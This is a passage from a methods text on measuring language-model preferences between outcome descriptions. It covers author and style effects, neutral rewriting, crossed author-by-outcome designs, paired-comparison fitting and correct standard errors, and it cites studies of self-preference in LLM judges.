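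Balance also leaves the content-by-author interaction. A generator may write vividly about health and drily about money. Suppose that effects of this kind, specific to one author and one category, have a standard deviation of 0.2. If a single author writes both categories, they cause an error of about 0.28 in the gap. Four generators reduce it to

$$\sqrt{2 \times \frac{0.2^2}{4}} \approx 0.14$$

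and eight generators to 0.10. Having each generator write more outcomes wouldn't reduce this error, because the additional descriptions would have the same strengths and weaknesses. Once the categories are reasonably large, another author is worth more than another batch of items.

Pooling can make rankings of individual outcomes less accurate. If four models write ten outcomes each, 600 of the 780 possible pairs have different authors, and each of those comparisons includes a difference between two author effects that wouldn't arise with a single author. Researchers who care about individual outcomes as well as category averages have to correct for this in their analysis.

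### Adding the author to the fit

One way to make the correction is to write the mean utility of outcome $i$ as a sum:

$$\mu_i = \beta_{\text{category}(i)} + a_{\text{author}(i)} + u_i$$

Here $\beta$ is the average for the outcome's category, $a$ is the author effect, and $u_i$ is the part specific to that outcome. The author effects sum to zero, and $u_i$ is assumed to be drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. Without this last assumption, the fit could raise $u_i$ by 0.3 for all of one generator's outcomes and lower its author effect by 0.3 without changing any prediction. Under the assumption, a generator's author effect reflects how much higher or lower its outcomes score than other authors' outcomes in the same categories.

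The estimate is rough in a small pool. If the content utilities within a category have a standard deviation of 0.8, the difference between the averages of two authors with ten outcomes each has a standard error of about 0.36, which is larger than a typical author effect in this example. Failing to detect an author effect among 40 outcomes is therefore weak evidence that there is none. With 500 outcomes divided among four generators, the standard error falls to about 0.10. A design in which every author describes every outcome is more efficient because differences in content cancel out.

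If the design is exactly balanced and the utilities are equally precise, adding the author term doesn't change the gap between categories. The term is useful when the balance is imperfect, for instance because one generator refused to describe some of the disasters. Researchers can also use it to subtract each author's effect from the utilities of that author's outcomes, which is reasonable if the outcomes were randomly assigned to generators. If the generators produced their own outcomes, a generator that produced better events will have a higher author effect, and subtracting it removes part of the evaluator's real preference.

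Another check is to remove one generator's outcomes, refit the utilities and recalculate the gap, repeating this for each generator. Suppose that health leads money by 0.2 among generator P's outcomes, by 0.3 among Q's and among R's, and by 1.2 among S's. The lead is 0.50 in the full pool, 0.60 without P, 0.57 without Q or R, and 0.27 without S. The evaluator still prefers health without S, but almost half of the lead depended on S's outcomes. Reading them may show whether S wrote badly about money or invented unusually good health outcomes.

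These refits need no new answers from the evaluator. Removing a quarter of the outcomes removes about 44% of the comparisons, because a comparison can be kept only if both of its outcomes are kept. In a fit like that of Mazeika and colleagues, a remaining outcome that had appeared in 36 pairs would still appear in about 27.

### Habits that the generators share

Two models from one developer may share much of their training, so they don't count as two independent authors. If eight generators were four pairs with identical habits, the error from uneven writing would be 0.14, the same as with four generators. Leaving out one member of a pair would reveal little, because the other would still be in the pool with the same habits. It is better to leave out all the models from one developer at once.

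Models from different developers also write alike. Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The answers formed two main clusters, a larger one describing time as a river and a smaller one describing it as a weaver. Mazeika and colleagues found that preferences also converge, with larger models having more similar utilities. They suggest that overlapping training data may be the cause. If generators and evaluators learned from much of the same text, they could plausibly share tastes in writing too.

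A writing habit shared by all the generators cancels when outcomes are compared if it affects every description equally, but not if it varies with content. Suppose every generator describes health outcomes through the people they help and money outcomes in the language of a bank statement, and this adds 0.3 to health's measured lead over money. Because the error is the same for each generator, the author effects can all be zero and the refits can agree perfectly. A researcher would naturally take that agreement as evidence that the whole lead comes from content.

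Detecting such a habit requires descriptions by authors who don't have it, in this case people. If people write half of the outcomes in each category without a model's help, the researcher can calculate health's lead separately for human and model descriptions. In the example, the lead would be 0.3 smaller for the human descriptions.

One person isn't enough, because that person may also write unevenly. Even with four people and four models, uneven writing of the size assumed earlier gives each group's estimate of the lead an error of 0.14 and the difference between the two estimates an error of 0.20, so a difference of 0.3 could easily be due to chance. People also share habits, so even a clear difference wouldn't show which estimate is closer to the evaluator's preference about content. If people and models each invented their own outcomes, the difference could come from their choice of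 topics, so both groups should describe outcomes from the same list for this comparison.

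## Rewriting every description in one neutral style

Pooling can make author effects cancel between category averages, but a comparison between two individual outcomes may still reflect who wrote each description. Neutral rewriting addresses this by having one writer, the rewriter, restate every description in the same plain style before the evaluator sees any of them. The wording then comes from one author, although the generators' choice of topics still affects the utilities.

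### Producing the plain versions

The rewriter can be a person or a language model, but it shouldn't be the evaluator, whose preference for its own writing could vary with content. A model from the same developer is little better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that, on medical questions, judges favoured answers from their own model family about as much as their own answers. Revealing which model had written each answer changed the effect by only about 8%, so hiding the models' names doesn't solve the problem. A study with several evaluators needs a rewriter unrelated to all of them.

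The rewriter's instructions fix the length and register of each description. For outcomes, they might specify one present-tense sentence of 8 to 20 words that keeps every number, person and condition and omits praise, metaphor and remarks about importance.

The rewriter also needs a rule about certainty. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 machine-learning papers in more confident and less confident language, and six models then reviewed both versions. Every reviewer scored the confident version higher more often than the reverse, by ratios from 1.3 to 7.0. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21.0% of the papers only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the less confident one. Versions with the features of native and non-native English received almost the same scores. In a follow-up with three of the reviewers, adding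 hedges such as "may" and "likely" to the confident versions lowered all three reviewers' scores. Hedges in the description of an outcome also affect its meaning, since a drug that may cure malaria is worth less than one that does. The rewriter should therefore keep the original's hedges and never add any.

Models given the same style instructions still write differently, so asking each generator to write plainly, though simpler, would not replace rewriting. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to tell which of four models had written a response. It was right 96.3% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. It was still right 93.0% of the time when the models were told to write one paragraph of at most 100 words, and 91.4% when they were told to use plain text without formatting.

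The rewriter should receive one description at a time, without its category, its author or the rest of the set. Macharla Vasu and colleagues similarly showed their rewriter each section of a paper without the others, so that it would change the style without adding content.

The neutral rewrite should also cover descriptions that are already plain, such as "You receive a kayak". If the researcher exempts these, the set has several authors again, and most of the exempt descriptions will come from whichever generator wrote most plainly. The rewriter may return a sentence unchanged, but this shouldn't happen often with elaborate originals. In the peer-review experiment, 57% to 80% of sentences stayed identical, which helped preserve the scientific content. In a set of outcomes, that rate would leave most of the wording as the original authors wrote it.

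### Checking that the meaning is unchanged

An invented example shows what can go wrong:

| Version | Description |
|---|---|
| Original | In a triumph for humanity, global poverty rates finally decline by roughly 10%. |
| Faithful rewrite | The global poverty rate declines by roughly 10%. |
| Rewrite that changes the content | The global poverty rate declines by roughly 10 percentage points. |

Both rewrites are plain, short and free of praise. But in the second, "10%" means ten percentage points, for example a fall from 20% of the world's population to 10% instead of 18%, and an evaluator could reasonably give it a much higher utility. The researcher, believing that only the style had changed, would attribute the increase to wording.

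Models make changes like this even when asked not to. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars. Asked only to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku changed "perhaps America is not ready" to a definite statement that America is not ready, and added a condition that would make it ready. Asked for minimal edits, the models cut the number of pronouns by 31% to 56%. A model that removes pronouns this way might rewrite "You receive a kayak" as a sentence that doesn't specify who receives the kayak.

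A researcher with 500 outcomes will probably want a model to check the rewrites, but such checks can miss many changes in meaning. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, made one small change in each of 80 passages, such as "some" to "all" or "roughly" to "exactly", and asked four models whether the meaning was the same. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly approved 12 of 73 passages in which nothing else had changed. When a rewriter had also reworded the surrounding sentences, DeepSeek wrongly approved 60 of 77. In one case its answer included the phrase "minor 'often' to 'always' shift", but it still approved the passage. Across the four models, rewording raised the rate of wrong approvals by 23 to 60 percentage points.

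A short checklist helped a great deal. Kaliutau told the models to check every factual claim, qualification, negation, possibility, frequency, scope and causal claim. Three of them then approved at most one altered passage each, although Gemma 4 31B still approved 19 of 80. Outcome descriptions should be easier to check because they have no surrounding sentences to obscure a change, but the rewriter may reword the whole sentence, which could make a change harder to spot. A researcher can test the check by planting a few known changes among the rewrites and counting how many it misses.

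Numerical similarity scores are a weaker safeguard. Macharla Vasu and colleagues compared embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a passage's meaning, before and after rewriting. The similarity was between 0.997 and 0.999, where 1 means identical. Vocabulary overlap was at least 0.992. They also used a model called AlignScore to test whether the original and the rewrite supported each other, and the scores ranged from 0.895 to 0.982. They counted hedges and "boosters" such as "clearly" to confirm that the style had changed as intended.

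This is a thorough validation by the standards of the field, but the embeddings barely detected the change that mattered most. The less confident papers contained 13.6 hedges per thousand words, about nine times as many as the originals, yet their similarity to the originals was still 0.998. Hedging can change what a paper claims, although Macharla Vasu and colleagues treat it as style. One of their sample rewrites changes "while preserving its underlying research content" to "while seeking to preserve" it, and a method that seeks to preserve something may fail. The reviewers may therefore have preferred the confident papers partly because those papers made stronger claims.

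Outcome descriptions are short, so a person can compare all 500 rewrites with their originals. Where several generators described the same outcome from a list, the person can also compare their plain versions with each other, since these should be almost identical. If three versions describe the poverty rate falling by a tenth and a fourth describes it falling permanently, the fourth generator probably added the permanence.

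### Checking that the author no longer shows

A classifier can also test whether rewriting has removed the signs of authorship, provided it is trained on rewritten text. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, trained a classifier on passages about financial risk written by seven models. It identified the author of 98.7% of the originals. Its accuracy fell to 96.7% after translation into another language and back, 53.1% after paraphrase and 29.0% after a rewrite in the style of company filings, compared with 14% by guessing. Much of the evidence of authorship was still in the rewritten text, in a form that this classifier hadn't been trained to use. A similar classifier whose training included rewritten examples was right more than 99% of the time on the same kinds of rewrites.

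Sun and colleagues also trained a classifier on rewritten text. It identified which of five chatbots had written a response 91.4% of the time after another model paraphrased the responses, and 58.1% of the time after that model summarised each one in a paragraph. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. A summary keeps little of the original phrasing, so some of the evidence must be in the content of the responses.

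A one-sentence description gives a classifier much less text to use, but even short text can still reveal which model wrote it. Sun and colleagues reached about 50% accuracy from only the first word or word fragment of a response, because chatbots often start with characteristic words such as "Certainly". A plain rewrite would remove such an opening. For outcomes, the researcher should put all descriptions of the same event in either the classifier's training set or its test set, so that it can't succeed by memorising events. If the generators invented their own outcomes, the classifier may still identify one that often writes about ocean conservation. Rewriting should not remove that difference, because it is part of the content.

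Even if a classifier can still identify the author after rewriting, the evaluator may not use the same clues. Barkhordar and Thapa removed style from code with a fixed set of rules instead of a model, and the programs passed the same tests afterwards. A trained classifier still picked the right author for 93% to 96% of the pairs that included code by GPT-5, and for 58% to 83% of the others. The language models did far worse when asked which program they or another named model had written. Ten of twelve results were close to chance, and GPT-5's accuracy at telling its own code from Grok's fell from 81.9% to 45.2%. However, the estimates are too rough to rule out effects of up to 14 points.

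The other two results followed a difference in length that the rules had not removed. Claude Haiku, for example, identified the longer program as its own in 64.5% of its comparisons with GPT-5, although its own program was longer in only 16%. This is a good reason to keep outcome descriptions the same length.

The same experiment suggests that a common style can reduce a shared author effect as well as an own-model premium. After normalisation, Gemini chose Claude Haiku's programs over DeepSeek's 48.9% of the time, down from 63.4%. Normalisation also made some programs identical, and dropping them cut the sample from 254 pairs to 184, but this is unlikely to explain the whole fall. If a classifier fails on the rewrites, that is strong evidence that the style is gone, but its success shows only that some trace remains, which the evaluator may or may not notice.

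### The rewriter's own influence

The rewritten set still has an author. Suppose that author $k$ described outcome $c$ and rewriter $r$ restated it. For an evaluator unrelated to the rewriter, the mean utility becomes

$$\mu_e(c) = v_e(c) + a_r + g_e(c,r) + \ell_e(c,k)$$

Here $\ell_e(c,k)$ is the original author's influence that remains after rewriting, such as an added fact or the order of information in the sentence. The rewriter's shared author effect $a_r$ cancels in every comparison because the same author writes every description, but the interaction $g_e(c,r)$ and the remaining influence $\ell_e(c,k)$ don't cancel.

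The wording effect that remains after rewriting may be small enough to ignore. In the earlier example, a generator model's wording added 0.5 to category A, a person described category B, and the evaluator chose A 58% of the time although B's content was worth 0.3 more. If rewriting removes four fifths of the 0.5, A keeps a wording advantage of 0.1 and the evaluator chooses it 42% of the time, close to the 38% that content alone would produce. If rewriting removes less than two fifths, the evaluator still appears to prefer A.

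The interaction is harder to deal with because it affects even a perfect rewrite. Abdulhai and colleagues found that revision by a model increased positive emotional language by 37% to 54% and negative emotional language by 24% to 38%. A rewriter that did this to descriptions of outcomes would widen the gap between them by making cures sound better and disasters sound worse. The essays also moved towards support for self-driving cars whichever model revised them, so switching rewriters might not help. These models were told to improve or correct essays, not to make them plain. A rule against emotional words should reduce the problem, but it may not eliminate it.

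Rewriting can even produce a larger error than a balanced pool. Earlier, uneven writing with a standard deviation of 0.2 gave an error of 0.28 in the gap between two categories when one author wrote everything, and 0.14 with four generators. Using a single rewriter is like having one author again. Ignoring any remaining traces of the original authors, rewriting improves on the pool of four only if the rewriter's unevenness is below 0.1, half that of an ordinary author. That is plausible for short factual sentences but much less so for long, vivid ones.

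### When removing style strengthens self-preference

Some of the best evidence on how rewriting affects a model's choices comes from experiments in which models judge answers. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3. The models answered multiple-choice questions from QuALITY, a dataset of stories and articles of about 4,200 words each, and gave a short reason for each answer. Each model then acted as a judge, choosing between its own answer and another model's.

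Mahbub and Feng kept only the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. They showed each pair in both orders and discarded decisions that changed with the order. They were particularly interested in cases where the judge's own answer was wrong, because a judge that picks its own answer there is making a mistake. The three larger models were better judges overall but lost more accuracy in these cases. DeepSeek-V3 picked its own answer over the other models' answers 73% of the time, but its answer was correct 66% of the time.

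In a separate prompt, the judges had to say which of the two answers they had written. Among cases where the judge was wrong, self-recognition and self-preference correlated at 0.63. This is consistent with judges favouring answers because they recognise them, but equally consistent with judges answering both questions by picking whichever answer they agree with.

To separate these explanations, Mahbub and Feng had Llama 3.3 70B replace two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms, avoiding common function words and any word that appeared in the question. The judges then recognised their own answers less often and chose the other model's correct answer more often. Four additional judges showed the same pattern. Mistral Small's accuracy in these cases rose from 26.8% to 33.5%, and the other three improved by just over three points each, while self-recognition fell by one to three points.

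Any loss of quality caused by the synonyms can explain only a small part of the effect. Mahbub and Feng showed the same edited pairs to judges that had written neither answer. If the edits had made the answers worse, these judges should also have turned against the edited answers, but their preferences changed much less than those of judges assessing their own work. Thirty people compared 500 answers before and after editing, with five judgements per answer, and showed no preference for either version. OpenAI's o3 model also found little difference.

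Mahbub and Feng found that self-recognition and self-preference both rose when they had each judge paraphrase the other model's answer, even though substituting two synonyms had helped. The paraphrase was meant to put both answers in the judge's own style. Their explanation is that with no difference in style to go on, the judge picked the answer it agreed with, which was its own wrong one. The paraphrase might also have weakened the other model's reasoning. The comparison with outside judges doesn't rule this out, because it concerned the synonyms.

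Mahbub and Feng also tested style against belief by pairing the judge's chosen option with a reason written by the other model, and the other model's correct option with a reason written by the judge. The three stronger models became more likely to choose the correct option, which they had originally rejected, when it came with their own explanation. The two weaker models instead chose their original option more often when the other model had argued for it. This suggests that familiar wording can outweigh a prior opinion, at least in stronger models, though a model may also find its own arguments more convincing for reasons other than their phrasing.

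Mahbub and Feng also had a model restyle code without changing what the code did. Two Llama judges then became better, or at least no worse, at recognising that another model's program was right and their own was wrong. When Llama 3.3 70B judged its own programs against GPT-3.5 Turbo's, accuracy rose from 22.7% to 54.5%.

### Why the reversal matters less for outcomes

Paraphrasing removes the style, but a judge that is wrong about which answer is correct still chooses according to its mistaken opinion, so it remains unreliable. Mahbub and Feng conclude that self-preference can't be eliminated completely, because that would require the judge to ignore its own beliefs about what is correct.

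Preference elicitation, by contrast, aims to measure how a model responds to content. There is no correct answer to whether a model should prefer a kayak or a fall in poverty. If a common style makes an evaluator rely more on content, neutral rewriting is working as intended. The reversal is a failure only when agreement with the content is a nuisance.

Rewriting a description in a neutral style doesn't remove content that its author added. Suppose an evaluator wrote the original description of a carbon tax and included its own belief that the tax would reduce emissions. A faithful rewrite keeps that claim, so the evaluator's utility for the tax will include a response to its own addition. The evaluator may respond to the claim more strongly once the style is plain. The researcher therefore has to decide before rewriting whether reasons and consequences count as part of the outcomes, and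 the rewriter has to include or remove them in every description accordingly.

The paraphrasing experiment also differs from the procedure described above in that the judge itself did the rewriting and rewrote only one of the two answers. Mahbub and Feng note that they did not explore the effect of changing both.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, changed both. They measured self-preference against "gold judgments", the combined verdicts of three strong models, which stood in for the true quality of an answer. If a model chooses its own answers 60% of the time and the gold judgments favour them 50% of the time, its bias is 10 percentage points. To test the gold judgments, they had people compare two models' answers to 100 instructions. The people preferred the larger model's answer 63% of the time and the gold judgments favoured it 66% of the time, but the two agreed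 on only 74 of the instructions.

DeepSeek-V3 then rewrote the answers of both models in each pair, and Chen and colleagues removed it from the gold panel so that it wouldn't judge its own wording. The bias fell in all four of the cases they describe:

| Model | Common style | Bias before | Bias after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 |
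| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The two Llama models lost about 60% of their bias and the two Qwen models 30% to 40%. The Llamas were base models, which hadn't been trained to follow instructions, so their figures may not apply to the models researchers usually study. Chen and colleagues suspect the remaining bias comes from content.

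Their evidence that the rewriting preserved meaning is weak. They plotted the embeddings of one model's answers before and after rewriting, and the two sets overlapped. But embeddings can stay almost the same while claims change, as the hedges in the peer-review study showed. DeepSeek-V3 may also have polished the rougher answers, leaving less for the judges to disagree about. Still, the results support rewriting every text with an outside model, though this may remove only part of the effect. If a shared author effect shrank by only 30%, the ranking of categories A and B in the earlier example would still be wrong.

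### Does the style have to be neutral?

Arguably, no style is neutral. Evaluators may have learned to associate plain, impersonal sentences with reliable sources or with bureaucracy. In the study by Abdulhai and colleagues, the essays that models revised were unlike any that people had written. Prose that a model writes to be neutral may be just as distinctive.

The usual reply is that comparisons need a common style, which doesn't have to be neutral. If plain wording lowers every option's utility by 0.3, the choices stay the same. The experiment by Chen and colleagues supports this, since self-preference fell in both the attractive and the humorous style, and neither is neutral.

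The reply holds only if the style affects every outcome equally. "You receive 500 dollars" loses nothing in a plain style, but "An old friend forgives you after years of silence" may become "A friend forgives you for a past disagreement", which omits the long silence and much of the reason to care. If the plain style lowers the scores of outcomes about friendship by 0.3 and leaves those about money unchanged, every comparison between the two groups shifts by 0.3. A common style is therefore enough for ranking sums of money, but less dependable for deciding whether a model values friendship above money. As with pooling, even a constant effect can move an outcome across the zero point.

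Rewriting a description in a plain style can remove content that should have been kept. It also changes the tone, and no instruction can guarantee that a flat tone suits a description of friendship as well as it suits one of money. To measure the effect of tone, a researcher can have the whole set rewritten in a warmer style with the same facts and compare the results. If friendship leads money by 0.1 in the plain version and by 0.4 in the warm one, the evaluator prefers friendship in both, but the size of the preference depends heavily on the writing.

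## Crossing authorship with content: the design and the fitted model

A crossed design has every author describe every outcome, so it measures the author effect directly, whereas pooling gives only a rough estimate and rewriting gives none. The evaluator can choose between two authors' descriptions of the same outcome, and if it keeps choosing the same author's, the wording must be the reason. Suppose that four authors (the generator models P and Q and two people) each describe the same 40 outcomes, producing 160 texts.

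### Writing from a fact sheet

The versions are comparable only if they state the same facts, so the researcher writes a fact sheet for each outcome, with short notes covering everything a description must include. For the fall in poverty, the sheet might read "global poverty rate; down by a tenth of its present level; cause and duration not given". The facts are given as notes because authors might copy a finished sentence. Each author turns the notes into one sentence without seeing the other versions, and the human authors do so without a language model.

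The instructions should cap the length and forbid added facts, but they shouldn't prescribe a style. Authors told to write plainly would differ less than usual, and the experiment would understate the author effect. In an invented example, the four versions might look like this:

| Author | Description | Matches the sheet? |
|---|---|---|
| Model P | The global poverty rate falls to nine tenths of its current level. | Yes |
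| Model Q | Worldwide poverty drops, taking the global rate down by a tenth. | Yes |
| Person 1 | The share of the world's people who are poor goes down by a tenth. | Yes |
| Person 2 | A tenth of the world's poor escape poverty for good. | No |

The last version fails because "for good" adds a duration that the sheet doesn't give. A poverty rate can also fall because the population grows, without anyone escaping poverty.

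Someone who doesn't know who wrote which version should compare all four with the sheet, using a checklist like the one for rewrites. A faulty version goes back to its author, because a correction by the researcher would give the text a second author. If the author still can't produce a faithful version, it is best to drop that outcome for all four, so that they all describe the same set of outcomes.

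*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* compares two published experiments to show why it matters whether texts are written from the same facts. The estimated own-model premium was 0.148 when models answered questions using passages they had written from their own knowledge, but only 0.019 when all the texts described the same products, papers or films from the same facts. A model's own passage also agrees with what the model already believes, so the larger figure reflects both how much the model likes the wording and how much it agrees with the content. The experiments differ in other ways too, but giving every writer the same fact sheet at least removes this ambiguity.

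Because every author describes the same facts, the crossed design measures the influence of an author's wording but not of the facts the author would have chosen freely. An author who usually adds good news to every description can't do so here, and may seem to have no effect.

The evaluator should see the options labelled only "Option A" and "Option B", without author names. A displayed name is a separate factor from wording. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) found that models generally favoured whichever model name a prompt had told them was their own, even if it was a rival's. Real names also carry reputations, as Chae and colleagues point out, so a label such as "Claude" could change a score for reasons unrelated to self-preference.

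### What each kind of pair reveals

The 160 texts form 12,720 possible pairs:

| Pair | Number | What the difference in utility contains |
|---|---|---|
| Same author, different outcomes | 3,120 | Content and interaction |
| Same outcome, different authors | 240 | Author effects and interaction |
| Different outcomes and different authors | 9,360 | Content, author effects and interaction |

In same-author pairs, the shared author effect and any own-model premium cancel. If P and Q both describe the fall in poverty, the content cancels instead, and the choice shows whose wording the evaluator prefers.

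Pairs that differ in both content and author test whether the two influences add up. Suppose that the fall in poverty is worth 1.2 more than the kayak, that P's wording is worth 0.3 more than Q's, and that the noise in a difference has a standard deviation of 1. If the influences add up, the evaluator should choose the fall in poverty 93% of the time when P describes it and Q describes the kayak, and 82% of the time when the authors are swapped.

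If both figures are 88%, the evaluator favors P's wording over Q's only when both describe the same outcome. An author effect measured only on same-outcome pairs would then greatly exaggerate the threat to a ranking of outcomes. The researcher can check for this by estimating the author effects twice, once from the 240 same-outcome pairs and once from the pairs that differ in both outcome and author.

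Position bias can cause the opposite error, because many evaluators will be nearly indifferent between two versions of one event. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had models from four families judge pairs of chatbot answers, and reversing the order of the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of cases. The paper counts these cases as ties, which removes the position bias but also discards any real preference the judge had. This method may therefore underestimate an author effect, so the researcher should report how often the order decided the choice.

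### Which pairs to ask about

Asking about all 240 same-outcome pairs is feasible. With two orders and ten answers per order, it takes 4,800 answers. Asking about all 12,720 pairs would take 254,400, more than Mazeika and colleagues collected from an evaluator for 500 outcomes.

A sample of the other pairs is enough. For example, the researcher could compare each text with eight others by the same author and with 16 that differ in both outcome and author. This adds 640 same-author pairs and 1,280 pairs that differ in both, or 38,400 answers, for a total of 43,200. Each text then appears in 27 pairs, including three with the other versions of its own outcome. About half of the added pairs can be random. The rest can have close provisional utilities and be chosen as in the procedure of Mazeika and colleagues.

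Their procedure also has an optional last step that the researcher should skip here. It fills in answers for untested pairs when the fitted model is confident of the result, then refits the model. If the first fit assumed that content and author effects are additive, the filled-in answers would make this assumption look better supported than it is.

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* used the probabilities that a model assigned to the possible answers instead of sampling answers repeatedly. With this method, the 240 pairs need only 480 prompts, one for each order of each pair. It works only for evaluators whose developers provide access to these probabilities, and not all do.

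### Fitting the additive and full models

*Models for Paired Comparison Data* describes a method, proposed by Springall in 1973, of writing an option's utility as a sum of the effects of its characteristics. In a crossed design these are the outcome and the author. The additive model gives the description of outcome $c$ by author $k$ the mean utility $v(c) + a_k$. With the noise of a difference set to 1, the probability that the evaluator chooses it over the description of outcome $d$ by author $l$ is

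$$\Phi\big(v(c)-v(d)+a_k-a_l\big)$$

Standard statistical software can fit this model as a probit regression, which uses the normal curve to model yes-or-no results. Each comparison becomes a row of numbers, with +1 for the outcome and author of one text and −1 for those of the other. When P's text about a fall in poverty is compared with Q's text about a kayak, the row has +1 for the fall in poverty, −1 for the kayak, +1 for P and −1 for Q. If P wrote both texts, P's entry is +1 − 1 = 0.

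Because of that zero, same-author pairs can't reveal author effects. If the researcher asked only about these pairs, the data would fall into four separate sets of 40 texts. According to *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, paired comparisons from two studies can be combined only if the studies share at least one option. These four sets share none, so P's author effect could take any value without changing a prediction.

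The additive model has 42 free means. The choice of zero fixes one of the 40 content utilities and one of the four author effects, which leaves 39 and 3. The full model gives each of the 160 texts its own mean, of which 159 are free. The remaining 117 describe the interaction:

$$159 - 42 = 117 = 39 \times 3$$

Same-author pairs can determine 156 of the 159 numbers, all but the three author effects. Same-outcome pairs can determine the 120 numbers that make up the author effects and the interaction, but they contain no information about whether the evaluator prefers the fall in poverty to the kayak.

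To test the interaction, the researcher can fit both models to about four fifths of the pairs and predict the choices in the rest. If the full model predicts better, author effects vary from one outcome to another. The full model should treat the 117 interaction terms as draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, because unconstrained terms would fit the noise in the answers. If that distribution has a standard deviation of 0.2, a text's utility typically differs by about 0.2 from the sum of its content utility and author effect.

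An apparent interaction between author and outcome can have other causes. If P's sentences are vague, the extra noise will make P's good and bad outcomes seem closer together than those of the other authors. Fitting a separate noise level for each author accounts for this and adds only three parameters. A single awkward sentence can also be mistaken for its author's real weakness in describing that outcome. Telling them apart requires a second version of each text by the same author, which doubles the number of texts.

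A narrower test is often more informative. Suppose 20 of the outcomes concern health and 20 concern money, and the researcher worries that P writes better about health. The researcher can calculate how often P's version beats Q's for each outcome, then compare the average for health with the average for money. This requires one comparison instead of 117 extra terms, and it checks for the error that would distort the gap between the categories.

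### Counting outcomes instead of answers

The 4,800 answers about same-outcome pairs are not independent of one another. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, illustrate the problem with the example of a manufacturer who compares two cat-food recipes over 56 meals but feeds only seven cats. Several meals eaten by one cat are evidence of what that cat likes, but much weaker evidence of what cats in general like. Here the outcomes correspond to the cats, because P may happen to have found a good phrase for one outcome, such as the kayak.

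Repeated answers from a language model can add very little. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven models judge ten times whether each of a set of responses agreed with a reference answer. If two judgments of the same item have correlation $\rho$, then $N$ judgments carry as much information as

$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

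independent ones. On the part of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong responses, the correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgments were worth between 1.07 and 1.81. Choices between two versions of an outcome may well be less repetitive than these judgments, but the same formula applies.

Suppose that P's version beats Q's in 55% of 800 answers, 20 for each of the 40 outcomes. If the answers were independent, the standard error would be 1.8 percentage points, and a lead of 5 points over an even split would be convincing. But P's share varies between outcomes, with a standard deviation of 22 points. The correct standard error is

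$$\frac{22}{\sqrt{40}} \approx 3.5$$

points, and a lead of 5 could easily be due to chance. Collecting ten times as many answers about the same outcomes would reduce the error only to about 3.1 points. Spreading the original 800 answers over 80 outcomes would reduce it to about 2.7.

The same mistake would have changed a conclusion in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*. An analysis of individual choices put the own-model premium 3.9 standard errors above zero. But the results varied across combinations of author and evaluator about four times as much as they would have if the choices were independent, and an analysis that accounted for this found no clear premium.

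Barr and colleagues show that tests in a regression can produce far too many false positives if the model allows outcomes to differ in their average but assumes that the effect under study is the same for all of them. The additive model makes this assumption about author effects, so its standard errors for those effects are too small whenever there is an interaction. The researcher should take the standard errors from the model that includes the interaction.

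Many programs can instead group the answers by outcome when calculating standard errors, but this adjustment is unreliable with few groups. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum, slightly more than the 40 outcomes here. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that resampling whole groups also understates the error when there are few groups. It is simpler to calculate one share per outcome and apply an ordinary t-test to the 40 shares. This works for same-outcome pairs because each belongs to a single outcome, whereas a choice between the fall in poverty and the kayak belongs to two.

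The sample of authors is also small, so the experiment can show that this evaluator prefers P's wording to that of two particular people, but not that it prefers model-written text in general.

### Why one evaluator isn't enough

Suppose P is the only evaluator and assigns its own versions 0.4 more utility than Q's. This gap could be a shared author effect, in which case every evaluator would show it, or an own-model premium, in which case only P would. Collecting more answers from P can't separate the two, because the regression column for "written by the evaluator" is identical to the column for "written by P".

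Human choices raise the same difficulty. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* analyses a survey in which 303 students in Vienna chose between six foreign universities. Good knowledge of Spanish raised the utility of Barcelona by 0.83. This effect could be estimated only because some students knew Spanish and others didn't. If all had known it, the effect would have looked like part of Barcelona's general appeal.

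Additional evaluators provide the missing contrast. Suppose that P's wording is worth 0.3 more than Q's to evaluators in general, and that P and Q each add a premium of 0.1 to their own text:

| Evaluator | Utility of P's version minus Q's | Choices for P's version |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 | 66% |
| Q | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 58% |
| A model that wrote neither | 0.3 | 62% |

Answers from P and Q alone show only that their premiums add up to 0.2. Adding the outside evaluator's answers shows that each premium is 0.1. Several outside evaluators are better than one, because a single evaluator might have unusual preferences. Each needs only the 240 same-outcome pairs, because content cancels in them, and so adds 4,800 answers to the total.

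Data from Awuni and colleagues show how misleading a single evaluator can be. Each judge scored only other models' answers, including those of one model from its own family. On a scale from 0 to 1, the Qwen judge scored Qwen's answers 0.160 higher than those of other families, while the Yi judge scored Yi's answers 0.004 lower. But the other judges also scored Qwen's answers higher than Yi's. Qwen's answers averaged 0.620 from the Qwen judge and 0.544 from the other judges, while Yi's averaged 0.497 from the Yi judge and 0.421 from the others. Both judges therefore scored their own family's answers 0.076 higher than the other judges did.

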